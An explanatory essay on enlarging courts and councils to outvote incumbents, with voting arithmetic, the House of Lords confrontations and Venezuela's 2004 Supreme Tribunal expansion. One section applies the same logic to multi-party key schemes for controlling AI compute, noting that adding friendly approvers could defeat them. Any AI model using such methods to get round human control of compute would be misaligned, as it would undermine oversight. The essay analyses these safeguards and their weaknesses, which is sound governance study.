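# Enlarging an institution's membership to outvote incumbent appointees

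## What it means to enlarge a body in order to outvote its members

A government that cannot dismiss the members of a court, council or committee can sometimes get its way by adding seats and filling them with enough supporters to outvote the existing members. In an invented country, for example, a nine-member council reviews new laws. Members serve twelve-year terms, and the constitution allows early dismissal only with a two-thirds vote of parliament and proof of a serious offence. A new government takes office with 55 per cent of the seats in parliament, too few to dismiss anyone. Three council members tend to side with it and six don't, so the council strikes down its laws by six votes to three. But an ordinary statute sets the size of the council and lets parliament elect its members by simple majority. Parliament increases the council from nine members to thirteen and elects four sympathetic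 lawyers. The next law survives by seven votes to six, with all nine original members still in their seats, on full pay and voting as they did before.

Enlarging a body to outvote its members means adding seats and filling them so that the body's decisions change, while the sitting members (the incumbents) stay in office. The common American word for this is "packing". The word implies an accusation, and many courts and committees grow for routine administrative reasons, so it fits only where someone has shown, or at least alleges, that the seats were added to change the decisions.

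Two rules made the tactic possible. The size rule fixes how many members a body has and how that number can be changed. The appointment rule sets who nominates and elects members, and by what majority. The procedure for changing the size matters more here than the number itself, because a fixed size of nine gives the incumbents very little protection if a bare majority can amend it.

### The four steps

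The government in the example did four things, and real enlargements involve the same four:

1. Change the size rule, so that there are new seats.
2. Control the appointment rule, either because it already favours the government or because the government rewrites it.
3. Fill the seats before anyone else gets the chance.
4. Win the votes, which means that the newcomers have to decide the way the government hoped.

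Any of these can go wrong. The legal scholars David Kosař and Katarína Šipulová (2023), in *Comparative court-packing*, collected cases from all over the world, and the most famous of them never got past the size rule. In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt, at odds with a conservative majority on the US Supreme Court over his New Deal legislation, proposed a bill that would have let him nominate one extra justice for every sitting justice who had served at least ten years and had declined to retire at seventy. Six justices were over seventy, so Roosevelt stood to gain six seats at once. The bill failed after a long political fight. (Roosevelt got a friendly court anyway: by the end of 1941, deaths and retirements had let him nominate seven of the nine justices in the ordinary way.)

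A government can create new seats and still fail to control who fills them. Suppose the hypothetical parliament had needed a two-thirds vote to elect council members. The government could still have created four seats, but it would have had to bargain with the opposition over every name, and would probably have ended up with four moderates or four empty seats. Where several offices share the selection, one of them can block appointments by doing nothing. The Czech president Václav Klaus declined to nominate candidates for ordinary vacancies on the Constitutional Court, and according to Kosař and Šipulová, the court's work suffered severely between 2003 and 2005.

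Filling the seats depends mostly on timing and existing vacancies. Russia's 1993 constitution enlarged the Constitutional Court from fifteen seats to nineteen. Two of the old seats were empty, so President Boris Yeltsin had six justices to appoint by 1995 instead of four.

No law can guarantee how new members will vote, because a judge with secure tenure is free to ignore whoever appointed them. In Argentina, however, after the Supreme Court grew from five judges to nine in 1990, it ruled in Carlos Menem's favour so readily that Argentines spoke of an automatic Menemist majority. A government may not need a majority of the whole body, because many top courts decide cases in smaller panels. Kosař and Šipulová point out that control of one important panel, such as the one that hears election disputes, can be enough.

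### Why governments choose it

Expansion is attractive because the incumbents keep their jobs and their votes, and no dismissed judge can sue or give interviews. Kosař and Šipulová call it the most common way of packing a court, in democracies and elsewhere, "perhaps because of its seemingly rule-of-law-compatible character". They gathered their cases for variety and did not try to count every one, so both the ranking and the explanation are informed judgements.

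Enlarging a council is quicker than removing its members. Removing six members requires making a case against each one and winning a two-thirds vote in parliament each time. Enlarging the council takes one legal act, and the majority changes as soon as the new members take their seats. Undoing the change is much slower, because the new members have the same secure tenure as the others, and the next government would need a two-thirds vote to remove each of them.

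The public justification for enlarging a court may be true. A government can say that nine people cannot keep up with the caseload, or that nine elderly men from the capital do not represent the country. Efficiency and better representation are among the five justifications that Kosař and Šipulová found most often in practice, along with a transition to democracy, widespread judicial corruption and an earlier round of packing. They don't treat these as mere pretexts. Law has become more complex, and top courts have grown partly so that they can divide into specialised chambers. A country with the racial or ethnic history of South Africa or Rwanda might also have a legitimate interest in changing who sits on the bench. Kosař and Šipulová are much warier of enlarging a court to balance it ideologically, since there is no agreement on how far, if at all, a court should mirror current political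 opinion. Roosevelt's official reason in 1937 was that the Supreme Court was inefficient, which the Court quickly rebutted.

A government that enlarges a court can lose control of it when a successor does the same. Argentina's Supreme Court went from eight judges to five in 1950, up to seven in 1958, back to five after the coup of 1966, up to nine under Menem and down to five again in 2006.

### How it differs from other ways of dealing with an awkward body

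Enlarging a body makes each incumbent's vote count for less, but leaves the incumbents in their seats and the body's powers intact. Dismissal, by contrast, removes particular members, as when El Salvador's Legislative Assembly removed five constitutional judges on its first day in May 2021. Early retirement removes everyone above a certain age. In 1977, for example, Bangladesh lowered the retirement age for judges from sixty-five to sixty-two, which immediately forced several justices out. Abolition removes the whole body, including its incumbents. Cutting a body's powers leaves every member in place but takes away the matters they used to decide.

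Kosař and Šipulová define court-packing differently, as any deliberate change in the membership of an existing court that departs from settled constitutional norms and either creates a new majority or weakens the old one. An ordinary appointment after a judge's death doesn't count, even if it changes the court's majority. They distinguish three strategies. Expanding adds judges. Emptying reduces the number of sitting judges, whether by law or by leaving seats vacant. Swapping replaces judges while the total stays the same, through techniques such as early retirement, impeachment and the "golden parachute", a comfortable post elsewhere for a judge who agrees to resign. Enlargement covers only the first strategy, expanding. In their scheme, abolishing a court or stripping its jurisdiction isn't packing but falls under the wider heading of court-curbing.

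Their definition also leaves motive out. A reform that shifts the majority as a side effect still qualifies, and so does one whose appointees later turn out to be independent. That is reasonable for scholars who want to assess a plan before its outcome is known, but it makes their "packing" a broader term than the everyday accusation. They write only about the highest courts, but the same mechanics apply to other bodies that decide by counting votes, such as a committee that sets interest rates or a council that appoints judges.

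### Entrenchment

The founders of the invented council tried to protect it by putting the dismissal rule in the constitution. Suppose that amending the constitution takes a two-thirds vote in parliament. A government with 55 per cent of the seats can then neither use the dismissal rule nor rewrite it. Making a rule harder to change than an ordinary rule is called entrenchment. Some constitutions require a referendum instead of a two-thirds vote, or a second vote after an election.

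Entrenching one rule does not protect the others. The founders made the mistake of entrenching the rule on dismissal but leaving the size and appointment rules in an ordinary statute, perhaps because nobody thought of the number nine as a protection. Something similar happened in Venezuela in 2004. According to the campaign group Human Rights Watch, the constitution allowed Congress to remove a justice of the country's highest court only for serious offences and by a two-thirds vote, while a simple majority filled the new seats.

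It is unclear how much it would help to entrench the size rule as well, though that seems the natural remedy. A two-thirds requirement does not stop a party that holds two-thirds of the seats, as Hungary's governing party did when it enlarged the Constitutional Court. Kosař and Šipulová concluded in an earlier article, *How to Fight Court-Packing*, that formal safeguards in general are rarely enough to fend off an attempt to pack a court.

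### Keys in place of seats

An m-of-n scheme in cryptography works like a council that decides by counting votes. Any m of the n keyholders can together authorise an action, where a keyholder is a person, organisation or state whose cryptographic key counts towards the threshold m. In a 5-of-9 scheme, for example, nine organisations each hold a key, and a machine carries out an instruction only once it has valid approvals from any five of them. A thief who steals four keys cannot authorise anything. If four holders lose their keys or refuse to approve, the other five can still act, but if five refuse, the remaining four cannot. These protections depend on the number of keys staying at nine. If somebody manages to add five keys of their own while the threshold stays at five, they can authorise actions alone, and the original nine holders can no longer block them, even though they still have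 their keys.

Researchers have proposed using such schemes to control AI compute, the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. The main reason to want several approvals there is fear of concentrated power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) observes that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can delay or refuse orders. AI systems better than the top human experts at weapons development, hacking and political strategy could end that dependence, and a few executives or officials, or in the extreme case one person, might have sole access to them. The proposed remedies include requiring several people's permission to use a model without safeguards, and several officials' approval for orders to large groups of autonomous weapons.

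These measures often restrain the people in charge, so the problem looks much like the council's. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards while seizing power. It still thinks they are worth having, partly because removing them would hurt other powerful actors, who could resist. Adding friendly approvers might achieve the same end while drawing less attention, since no existing approver would be removed.

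*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the usual reasons for attaching the approvals to compute: large computing facilities are hard to hide, chips are physical goods that a supplier can withhold, chip use is measurable, and very few companies can make advanced chips. It describes several parties sharing the "start switch" for the riskiest training runs, with chips that begin work only when all the parties have signed. Its precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that takes more than one authorised person to open.

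It also calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It warns that shared control stops a lone actor from doing something reckless but gives everyone with a veto enormous power over technical progress, and that well-meant vetoes have blocked plenty of useful things before. Requiring five approvals out of nine instead of all nine would reduce this power, because no single holder could block a run. But a run could then go ahead over the objections of four holders, so the make-up of the nine would matter more.

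Nobody has built such a system for AI training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gave multiparty control of training runs the lowest of four feasibility grades and found no prototype. Some of the proposals Ansari reviewed would require every party's signature, while another would accept a majority of a defined set of governments. How to choose the signatories and what to do when one of them doesn't respond are still open questions.

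## How many new seats it takes to change the outcome

The government in the invented country added four seats, the fewest that would give it a majority, because three would only have produced a tie. A similar calculation works for any body that decides by counting votes. Suppose the body has n incumbents, a of whom already side with the enlarger, and the enlarger adds s seats. The enlarged body then has n + s members, and a + s of them support the enlarger.

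This calculation assumes that every newcomer votes as hoped, no incumbent changes sides and everyone turns up. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if those complications come later. The example from here on is a nine-member council on which the enlarger has two allies and loses every vote seven to two.

### The number under each voting rule

Under a simple majority, the enlarger's supporters have to make up more than half of the enlarged body, so a + s > (n + s)/2. This simplifies to:

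s > n − 2a

The right-hand side is the current margin of defeat, since n − a opponents minus a allies comes to n − 2a. The enlarger therefore has to add more seats than the votes it is losing by. In the example it loses by five, so it needs six new seats to win by eight votes to seven in a council of fifteen. Five seats would produce a seven-to-seven tie, which might be enough if a friendly chair has the casting vote or if the enlarger only wants to stop the council from acting.

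Some decisions need a larger share of the members, such as two-thirds. If q is the required share, then a + s ≥ q(n + s), which gives:

s ≥ (qn − a)/(1 − q)

If decisions require a two-thirds majority, the side adding seats in the example needs twelve new ones, which give it fourteen votes out of twenty-one. It starts with two votes when six are required, so it is four short. Each new seat adds one supporter but also raises the requirement by two-thirds of a vote, so it closes the gap by only a third of a vote, and closing a gap of four votes takes twelve seats. A nine-tenths requirement would take sixty-one new seats.

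If the rule instead names a fixed number of approvals m, which stays the same however large the body becomes, then new members don't raise the requirement at all:

s ≥ m − a

If the number of votes required, m, stays fixed at six, the enlarger needs only four new seats. If the rule instead requires two-thirds of the votes, the enlarger needs twelve, even though the two rules were equivalent on the original council. The fixed number also lets the enlarger act with six members out of thirteen, which is less than half, while the seven opponents can still act too. Once a body has at least 2m members, two groups with no members in common can approve contradictory measures.

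If decisions must be unanimous, no number of new seats can force approval, because each of the seven opponents keeps a veto. But one new member can block every decision, so adding a seat could still help someone who wants to paralyse a body whose members all agree.

The same results can be calculated from the opponents' side. The blocking group is the smallest number of members whose refusal stops a decision. On a council of n members with a threshold of m votes, it is n − m + 1. On the original council with m at six, any four members can block, and the enlarger has seven opponents. With m fixed, each added seat raises the blocking group by one, so four new seats raise it from four to eight, and the seven opponents are one vote short of blocking even when they all vote together.

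With a two-thirds share, the blocking group also grows from four to eight, but this takes twelve new seats. With a simple majority, it grows from five to eight with six new seats. Each of the three enlargements stops when the blocking group first exceeds the number of opponents.

Blocking a measure can take far fewer new seats than approving one. If the council needs two-thirds to act, the enlarger can block it with two new seats, because the opponents' seven votes out of eleven would fall just short of two-thirds. But if the council needs a fixed six votes, no number of new seats will block it, because the seven opponents already have enough votes to act. Enlarging a body with a fixed threshold makes measures easier to approve and so harder to block.

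### Adding members compared with replacing them

A government that could replace opponents with allies would need fewer new people than one that could only add members. Each replacement gives it one more supporter without changing the size of the body or the number of votes required, so it closes the gap by a whole vote. An addition closes the gap by only 1 − q of a vote, so one replacement is worth 1/(1 − q) additions, which is two at a simple majority and three at two-thirds. Where m is fixed, an addition also closes the gap by a whole vote, so one replacement is worth one addition.

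| Rule on a council of nine with two allies | New seats required | Vote afterwards | Replacements that would do instead | Additions per replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6 | 8 of 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Two-thirds share | 12 | 14 of 21 | 4 | 3 |
| Fixed threshold of six | 4 | 6 of 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Unanimity | No number is enough | None | 7 | No exchange rate |

Rounding can change these figures slightly. If four members of a ten-member council are allies, reaching a majority of six takes two replacements, but adding members takes three new seats rather than four, because seven of thirteen is a majority.

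Removing an opponent and leaving the seat empty, a strategy Kosař and Šipulová call emptying, is weaker than replacing the opponent. It adds no supporter, but when a decision requires a share q of the members, it lowers the number of votes needed by q. Each vacancy is therefore worth q/(1 − q) added supporters, which is one at a simple majority and two at two-thirds. If the required number of votes, m, is fixed, a vacancy doesn't help the enlarger reach it.

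If a government can add seats but cannot dismiss incumbents, it needs twice as many friendly appointees to win a simple majority as it would if it could replace them. This is a rough measure of how much a strong dismissal rule helps when the size rule is weak. Finding the extra appointees is a real obstacle for a government short of credible candidates, but probably a small one for a governing party with plenty of loyal lawyers.

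### Panels and chambers

When a court decides cases in small panels, the voting margins are also small. If a three-member chamber splits one to two against the enlarger, two new seats can change the result to three to two. Two new seats are also enough in a five-member chamber that splits two to three, making the vote four to three. The number of seats needed depends only on the margin, which can be as small as one vote in a chamber of any odd size.

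A government may find it easier to enlarge the whole court and leave the panels at three. The result then depends on who assigns judges to cases. Suppose the nine-member council draws its panels by lot. With two allies out of nine, the government has a majority on one panel in twelve. After adding six members, it has eight allies out of fifteen and a majority on about 55 per cent of panels. It would then win every vote of the full council but still lose nearly half of the cases heard by panels.

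Control over who hears each case can matter more than the new seats. Someone who can choose the three members for a particular case needs only two allies, and the side adding seats in the example already had two. A court that assigns cases at random is much harder to capture through a few appointments than one with the same members whose president picks the panel.

### Walkouts and disloyal newcomers

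Quorum rules, which set how many members must be present for a decision to count, can give the outvoted incumbents another way to resist. Suppose the enlarger has its eight votes out of fifteen, but the council can't sit unless two-thirds of its members, or ten people, attend. If the seven opponents stay at home, only eight attend and the council can't sit. To fill the quorum from its own side, the enlarger needs fourteen members out of twenty-one, which takes twelve new seats. With a two-thirds quorum, an enlarger that wants something approved therefore needs two-thirds of the members instead of a simple majority, provided the opponents are willing to boycott. A quorum fixed at six members would not have helped the opponents, because the eight could sit without them.

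The formulas also treat the newcomers as a bloc. *Annexations and Alliances*, a paper on the theory of voting power, uses "bloc" only for a set of voters who always vote the same way, and "coalition" for any set of voters, even if they never vote the same way. Six new judges appointed by the same government are a coalition in this sense, but they may not vote as a bloc.

A single defection can reverse a thin majority, since an eight-to-seven win becomes a seven-to-eight loss if one of the six newcomers sides with the incumbents. Insuring against d defectors takes d/(1 − q) extra seats, where q is the share of votes needed to win. Each feared defector therefore requires two more seats at a simple majority and three at two-thirds, but only one if the number of votes needed, m, is fixed. A cautious government would add more seats than the minimum, so a surplus doesn't by itself show that the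 government had another reason for the enlargement.

### Three confrontations with the House of Lords

The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, once had no limit on its size. Peers inherited their seats and ministers could not dismiss them, but ministers could press the monarch to create new ones. Ministers added peers this way once and threatened to do so again in 1832 and 1911.

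In December 1711 the government of Robert Harley, earl of Oxford, was losing votes in the Lords over its plans to end the War of the Spanish Succession. Eagles (2018) recounts in *By God my Lord, if you can bear this* that Oxford had found the bishops and the Scottish peers unreliable, and struggled to rally even peers who received government pensions in return for their votes. Queen Anne reluctantly agreed to create twelve new peers over the Christmas break. According to the *House of Lords Journal Volume 19*, they took their oaths on 2 January 1712, and at the same sitting the House voted to adjourn until 14 January, as the Queen had asked. Eagles calls the adjournment the ministry's first significant victory.

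Twelve extra votes can reverse a defeat by up to eleven votes. The earl of Wharton, an opponent, joked about bloc voting by asking whether the new "jury" would speak singly or through a foreman. Oxford had won in the short term, but nobody yet knew whether the twelve would stay loyal.

In 1719 a later government introduced a Peerage Bill that would have come close to fixing the size of the Lords by largely stopping the creation of peers. The bill, which failed to pass, was meant partly to prevent a repeat of 1712. Such a cap also preserves whatever majority exists when it takes effect, and Black's *Changing the House of Lords* describes the bill as an attempt to reshape the chamber to the advantage of George I and his supporters.

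The 1832 confrontation was over the Reform Bill, which extended the right to vote and took Commons seats away from many small boroughs. According to the timeline on The Peel Web, a history site, the bill passed its second reading in the Lords by 184 to 175 on 14 April, but on 7 May the government lost by 151 to 116 on a motion to postpone the clauses that took away the boroughs' seats. In just over three weeks, a majority of nine became a deficit of thirty-five, partly because the question was different and far fewer peers voted.

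Reversing a deficit of thirty-five takes thirty-six new peers. The prime minister, Earl Grey, asked for the power to create at least fifty, according to The Peel Web's *The Duke of Wellington and Reform*. William IV had agreed in January to create peers if the bill needed them, but now he accepted the government's resignation instead. The Duke of Wellington then failed to form an alternative government, and the king gave way. Most opponents of the bill stayed away from the remaining votes, and it became law without the new peers. In a speech reproduced on The Peel Web, Grey defended the request as constitutional, arguing that one purpose of the Crown's power to create peers was to prevent a permanent collision between the two Houses.

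The numbers were much larger by 1911, when H. H. Asquith's Liberal government wanted to pass the Parliament Bill, which would let a measure become law without the Lords' consent once the Commons had passed it three times. The king had promised to create peers if the Lords refused. In the final debate, recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 10 August 1911* (1911), one opposition peer put the membership at 600 and thought the government might win eighty or ninety of their votes. At full attendance, the formula n − 2a gives 420 to 440 new peers. Two days earlier, in Hansard's *Parliament Bill vote of censure*, Lord Curzon had quoted the Home Secretary as speaking of 400 or 500, about what the formula gives.

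Nobody expected full attendance, however. The same opposition peer predicted that only ninety to a hundred opponents would vote against the government, while some 400 stayed away. On those figures, a couple of dozen new peers would have been enough that night. But the 400 could come back for a later vote, and the peer warned that even 200 new members might be in a minority if the others came up from all parts of the country. The government's spokesman, Lord Morley, told the House that the king would create enough peers "to guard against any possible combination of the different Parties in opposition". A government that means to keep such a promise has to plan for the highest opposition turnout it might face, rather than rely on the last recorded vote.

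Some peers thought the threat was a bluff, and Morley read the statement out twice to convince them. This worked, and the government won by 131 votes to 114. According to PoliticsHome, its side consisted of 81 government supporters, 13 bishops and 37 Tory peers. If the 37 had stayed at home, the government would have lost by 20, and if they had voted against, it would have lost by 57. In a simple majority vote, an opponent who abstains improves the government's margin by one, as much as a new supporter does. An opponent who switches sides improves it by two, as much as replacing an opponent with a supporter. The government gained these votes from sitting members by threatening to create new peers, without having to create any.

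Asquith had a list of 249 possible peers. With the 81 government supporters, they would have made 330 votes, enough to win unless at least that many opponents turned up, but well short of what a full House would have required. It's hard to know whether the government would have stopped at 249.

Both sides could also see that the threat had limits. Lord Salisbury, an opposition peer, observed that the next government could create peers of its own. Another speaker pointed out that the chamber had room for only 275 people and would have three members for every place if its numbers rose to 900. Curzon doubted whether the new peers would stay loyal, and said the government could use them only "as long as their political fidelity lasts".

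### When a new member makes an old one more powerful

When each member has one vote, adding s members to a body of n reduces each existing member's share of the power from 1/n to 1/(n + s). An existing member's power can increase, however, if members have different numbers of votes. The political scientist Steven Brams and a co-author identified this exception, now known as the paradox of new members. Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, found real instances of it when new states joined the US Electoral College and new countries joined the European Community's Council of Ministers.

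*The Paradox of New Members* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2007) describes a body whose three members have 3, 2 and 2 votes, where a proposal needs 5 votes to pass. The largest member has a veto, because the other two have only 4 votes between them. If a fourth member joins with 1 vote and the requirement stays at 5, the newcomer and the two-vote members can pass a proposal together, so the largest member loses its veto. Each two-vote member now has more influence, even though its share of the votes has fallen from 2 out of 7 to 2 out of 8.

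The Banzhaf index measures each member's share of voting power. A member is critical to a winning combination if the combination would lose if that member left. The member's share is the number of combinations in which it is critical, divided by the total of those numbers for all members. Before the enlargement, the large member is critical in three combinations and each medium member in one, so their shares are 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Afterwards, the large member is critical in five, each medium member in three and the new member in one. The large member's share falls to about 42 per cent, and each medium member's rises to 25 per cent.

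The large member can also be the one who gains. If the original three need only 4 votes, any two of them can pass a proposal, and each has a third of the power. If the fourth member joins and the threshold rises to 5 votes, still a simple majority, the two medium members can no longer win on their own, and the large member's share of the power rises from 33 to about 42 per cent.

Drouvelis and colleagues tested this with 160 students at the University of Nottingham, who bargained over how to divide 120 points. In each round, the computer picked one person's proposal at random and the group voted on it. In theory, a medium member should earn an average of about 1 point when the large member has a veto, and about 30 once the fourth member joins. In the version that starts with three equally powerful members, the large member's average earnings should rise from 40 to about 45. Average earnings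 moved in the predicted direction in both cases. However, the students were dividing a fixed prize, which is quite different from judges deciding whether a law is valid.

A striking real case is Luxembourg, which had 1 of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1973. A qualified majority required 12. The other members had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes, all even numbers, so they could never reach exactly 11 and Luxembourg's vote could never decide the result. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) recounts that Brams and Affuso later found that Luxembourg gained power with each enlargement they examined. Kovács and colleagues expect a similar effect if six Western Balkan countries join today's European Union, with the least populous members gaining power and the largest losing it. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia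 joined as well, every current member would lose some power.

Working out such effects in advance can be very hard. *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024) deals with choosing new members from a list to change or preserve an old member's power. With unequal votes, this problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which computer scientists believe contains problems far harder than those whose answers a computer can check quickly. This result concerns the worst case as bodies grow. For a body of twelve, a laptop can go through all 4,096 combinations almost instantly. Later computations also suggest that the paradox, though not rare, is usually small in bodies of moderate size.

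Courts and committees mostly give each member one vote, but a faction that votes together acts like a single member with several votes. A government that adds too few seats can therefore end up depending on a small faction. Suppose a nine-member council has two government supporters, five hardline opponents and two moderate opponents. The hardliners are a majority on their own, so the moderates have no influence. The government then adds four supporters, two fewer than it needs for a majority. The council now has thirteen members, of whom six are government supporters, five are hardliners and two are moderates, and a majority is seven. No faction can win alone and any two can win together, so the two moderates have as much power as the six government supporters. With six new seats, the government would have had eight of fifteen votes and would not have needed the moderates.

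## Changing the number by ordinary vote in Venezuela in 2004

In early 2004 Venezuela's highest court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, had twenty justices. Venezuelan lawyers generally considered ten of them allies of President Hugo Chávez and ten opponents. One extra seat would have given the government a majority of the full court, but it added twelve. Human Rights Watch's *The Courts* attributes the expansion to anger over a series of rulings, above all one about a failed coup and one about a petition for a vote to remove Chávez from office.

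The justices who opposed the government had been appointed under Chávez, not by an earlier government. A Constituent Assembly full of his supporters had appointed the first justices in December 1999, practically overnight. A year later the new National Assembly replaced those who had shown some independence and gave the whole bench twelve-year terms, according to Casal Hernández (2020), in *The Constitutional Chamber and the Erosion of Democracy in Venezuela*. But many of the justices appointed in 2000 owed their seats to Luis Miquilena, a former interior minister and Chávez's mentor, and followed him when he broke with Chávez, according to Quico and Capablanca in *Crafting a Chavista Court*, a blog post written partly by a Venezuelan legal scholar under a pseudonym. In August 2002 a narrow majority of the Tribunal refused to open a criminal case against four generals accused of joining the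 coup that had removed Chávez for a few days that April, which showed the government that friendly appointees could defect as a group.

### The recall petition

Venezuelans can vote to remove a president before the term ends if enough voters sign a petition for a referendum. The opposition's petition had about 2.7 million signatures. In March 2004 the National Electoral Council, which runs elections, threw out 876,017 of them, which left too few for a referendum.

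The opposition went to the Tribunal's Electoral Chamber. Lawyers identified two of its three members with the opposition. On 15 March the chamber ordered the Council to count the signatures. Eight days later the Constitutional Chamber, where the government had a three-to-two majority, decided that it could review the ruling and overturned it. Casal Hernández notes that the constitution hadn't settled whether one chamber outranked another. The opposition had to collect signatures again.

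So the government had already won the case when it began enlarging the court. Quico and Capablanca think it wanted insurance in case it lost the referendum or won only narrowly, since any dispute over the result would start in the Electoral Chamber. Chávez won comfortably in August, four months before the new justices took their seats.

### Two seats for every chamber

The National Assembly passed a new organic law of the Supreme Tribunal in May 2004, and Chávez signed it a day later. The law raised the number of justices from twenty to thirty-two by adding two to each of the six chambers. The Constitutional Chamber went from five members to seven, and the Electoral, Political-Administrative, Civil, Criminal and Social chambers went from three to five each.

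Two loyal new judges were enough to give the government a majority in the Electoral Chamber and in any other three-member chamber where it already had at least one ally. These chamber majorities probably explain the twelve added seats better than the balance of the full court does.

If the Electoral Chamber was the real target, two new seats there would have been enough. Human Rights Watch's *Separation of Powers Under Assault* notes that this chamber had the fewest cases and the weakest claim to extra justices, and suggests that this may be why the government insisted on enlarging all six chambers. Adding seats only to the Electoral Chamber would have been hard to explain as anything but a response to the March ruling.

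### The two-thirds rule and its exception

The 1999 constitution didn't fix the number of seats on the court, although Human Rights Watch describes it as creating a court of twenty. Article 262 names the six chambers and leaves their composition to an organic law, a special class of statute that includes those organising public institutions. The Assembly could therefore set the court's size, and the question was what majority it needed.

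Article 203, in the part of the constitution headed *Passage of Laws*, requires a two-thirds vote for organic laws, but the requirement is narrower than it sounds:

- The two-thirds are of the members present, and they vote on whether to admit the bill before debate begins.
- Laws that the constitution itself calls organic are exempt.
- The same two-thirds vote applies to amending organic laws.

Human Rights Watch argued that the governing coalition had ignored this rule. It said the Assembly needed a two-thirds majority because it was modifying a law about the structure of a state institution, but had used a simple majority.

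The text can be read another way. Article 262 refers to the Tribunal's organic law, so the Assembly could argue that the exemption applied. The bill also replaced an organic law of 1976 instead of amending it, which might avoid the sentence about amendments. On that reasoning, however, a majority could escape the two-thirds rule for any amendment to these laws by repealing the old text and passing a new one. Both readings are arguable. Under the looser one, the constitution protected the size of the highest court less well than it protected many minor laws.

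The surviving public justification was more practical than legal. Álvarez, a defender of the law quoted in the New York Times, blamed a tangled and polarised legislative process: "That is why we had to change the process in the Congress." Quico and Capablanca write that the majority rewrote the Assembly's rules of debate to get the bill through. According to Human Rights Watch, the majority also merged articles to shorten discussion of each one, and changed the substance of the text after members had voted on it.

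### Choosing the new justices

The law also settled the appointment rule. A nominee needed a two-thirds majority of the Assembly, but if three votes failed to produce one, a simple majority was enough in the fourth.

A coalition that knows it can win the fourth vote has no reason to bargain during the first three, so the opposition could delay a nominee but couldn't force a compromise candidate. All twenty incumbents had received at least two-thirds of the vote. Venezuelan jurists disagreed about whether the constitution required that margin, and the constitutional lawyer Brewer-Carías (2015) argues that it did.

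The coalition could also control the shortlist. The constitution required a committee drawn from different sectors of society to screen the candidates. The 2004 law gave five of the committee's eleven seats to members of the Assembly, who are politicians rather than representatives of civil society, and let the Assembly choose the other six by simple majority (Brewer-Carías, 2007).

### Annulling appointments

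The 2004 law also made it easier to get rid of incumbents. It kept the constitution's two-thirds vote for removing a justice, but let a simple majority "annul" a justice's appointment on any of three grounds: the justice had given false information when appointed, had shown a public attitude that harmed the Tribunal's prestige, or had undermined the working of the judiciary. The last two grounds are vague enough to cover almost any unpopular ruling.

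The attorney general, the ombudsman and the comptroller could also suspend a justice by agreeing unanimously that the justice had committed a serious offence and should be removed. The suspension lasted until the Assembly voted on removal. The Assembly was supposed to vote within ten days but often ignored such deadlines, so a suspension could last indefinitely without a two-thirds vote.

The coalition used these powers within weeks. An injunction from the Tribunal had kept Franklin Arrieche, who wrote the 2002 ruling on the generals, in his seat for two years. In June 2004 the Assembly annulled his appointment by simple majority, and this time the Constitutional Chamber rejected his appeal. Alberto Martini and Rafael Hernández, the two regular members of the Electoral Chamber behind the March ruling, retired in July to avoid suspension.

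These departures make it harder to say what the extra seats achieved. Replacing those three opponents would have turned the full court's ten-to-ten split into a thirteen-to-seven government majority without any enlargement. In the Electoral Chamber, two replacements would have given the government all three seats.

The extra seats gave the government more protection against another defection. In December 2004 the Assembly filled the twelve new seats and five vacancies, including those of the three departed justices, in a single day. These seventeen justices were a majority of the thirty-two, so they could have won every vote of the full court even if every older ally had turned against Chávez, as Miquilena's appointees had. Without the enlargement, the five new appointees would have needed the votes of at least six older justices to form a majority.

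The coalition also named thirty-two substitutes, who sit when a justice is on leave or steps aside from a case. Human Rights Watch reported that opposition members didn't see any of the names until the vote. Congressman Pedro Carreño said openly of the selection, "This time we will not score own goals."

### The government's defence

Supporters of the law said that the justices had too much work. When Human Rights Watch asked four sitting justices and one former justice about this, they agreed that most of the chambers were coping. Human Rights Watch later reported that only the Constitutional and Political-Administrative chambers had trouble keeping up. Even the Tribunal's president, Iván Rincón, whom lawyers regarded as a Chávez ally, said that extra justices in the other chambers would only help with administrative tasks. At most, the workload argument justified about four of the twelve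 new seats, and hiring more clerks might have been enough.

Another defence was that opposition justices were already deciding cases on political grounds. Human Rights Watch's *Rigging the Rule of Law* (2004) accepted that this might be true of some of them, and that parts of the opposition had broken the law to remove Chávez, but argued that the remedy for partisan judging was to make the court more independent. Officials also promised to use their new powers with restraint. Human Rights Watch considered this irrelevant because the constitution was supposed to protect justices whether or not those in power chose to show restraint.

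One defence was that the government was only "unpacking" a court that its predecessors had packed. Human Rights Watch's memo *Questions and Answers* (July 2004) replied that only two of the twenty justices had sat on the highest court before Chávez became president. According to the memo, an assembly with a Chávez majority had chosen all twenty in 1999 and another had confirmed them in 2000, both times with two-thirds support. It also noted that US senators had rejected the same argument from Roosevelt in 1937.

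The memo slightly oversimplifies the history, since Casal Hernández describes the Assembly replacing some of the justices in 2000. But this weakens the government's defence, because the government had by then picked the court twice.

The memo also conceded that the constitution might not require a two-thirds vote to select a justice. It objected to a slim majority choosing twelve justices at once. That objection seems right, although it would apply equally to any legislature that enlarges a court and immediately fills the new seats, even if each step is lawful.

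### What the enlarged court decided

In March 2005 the Constitutional Chamber, which had seven members, annulled the full Tribunal's ruling that had spared the four generals. In 2007 the Tribunal declined to stop the government from taking RCTV, a television station critical of Chávez, off the public airwaves. It also refused to examine his proposed constitutional amendments before the referendum on them.

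Control of the Tribunal also brought control of the lower courts. Luis Velázquez Alvaray, a main sponsor of the law in the Assembly, received one of the new seats and then became president of the commission that appoints and dismisses lower-court judges. He presided over the removal of about 400 of them. Most judges held provisional or temporary posts, so the commission could dismiss them without a hearing.

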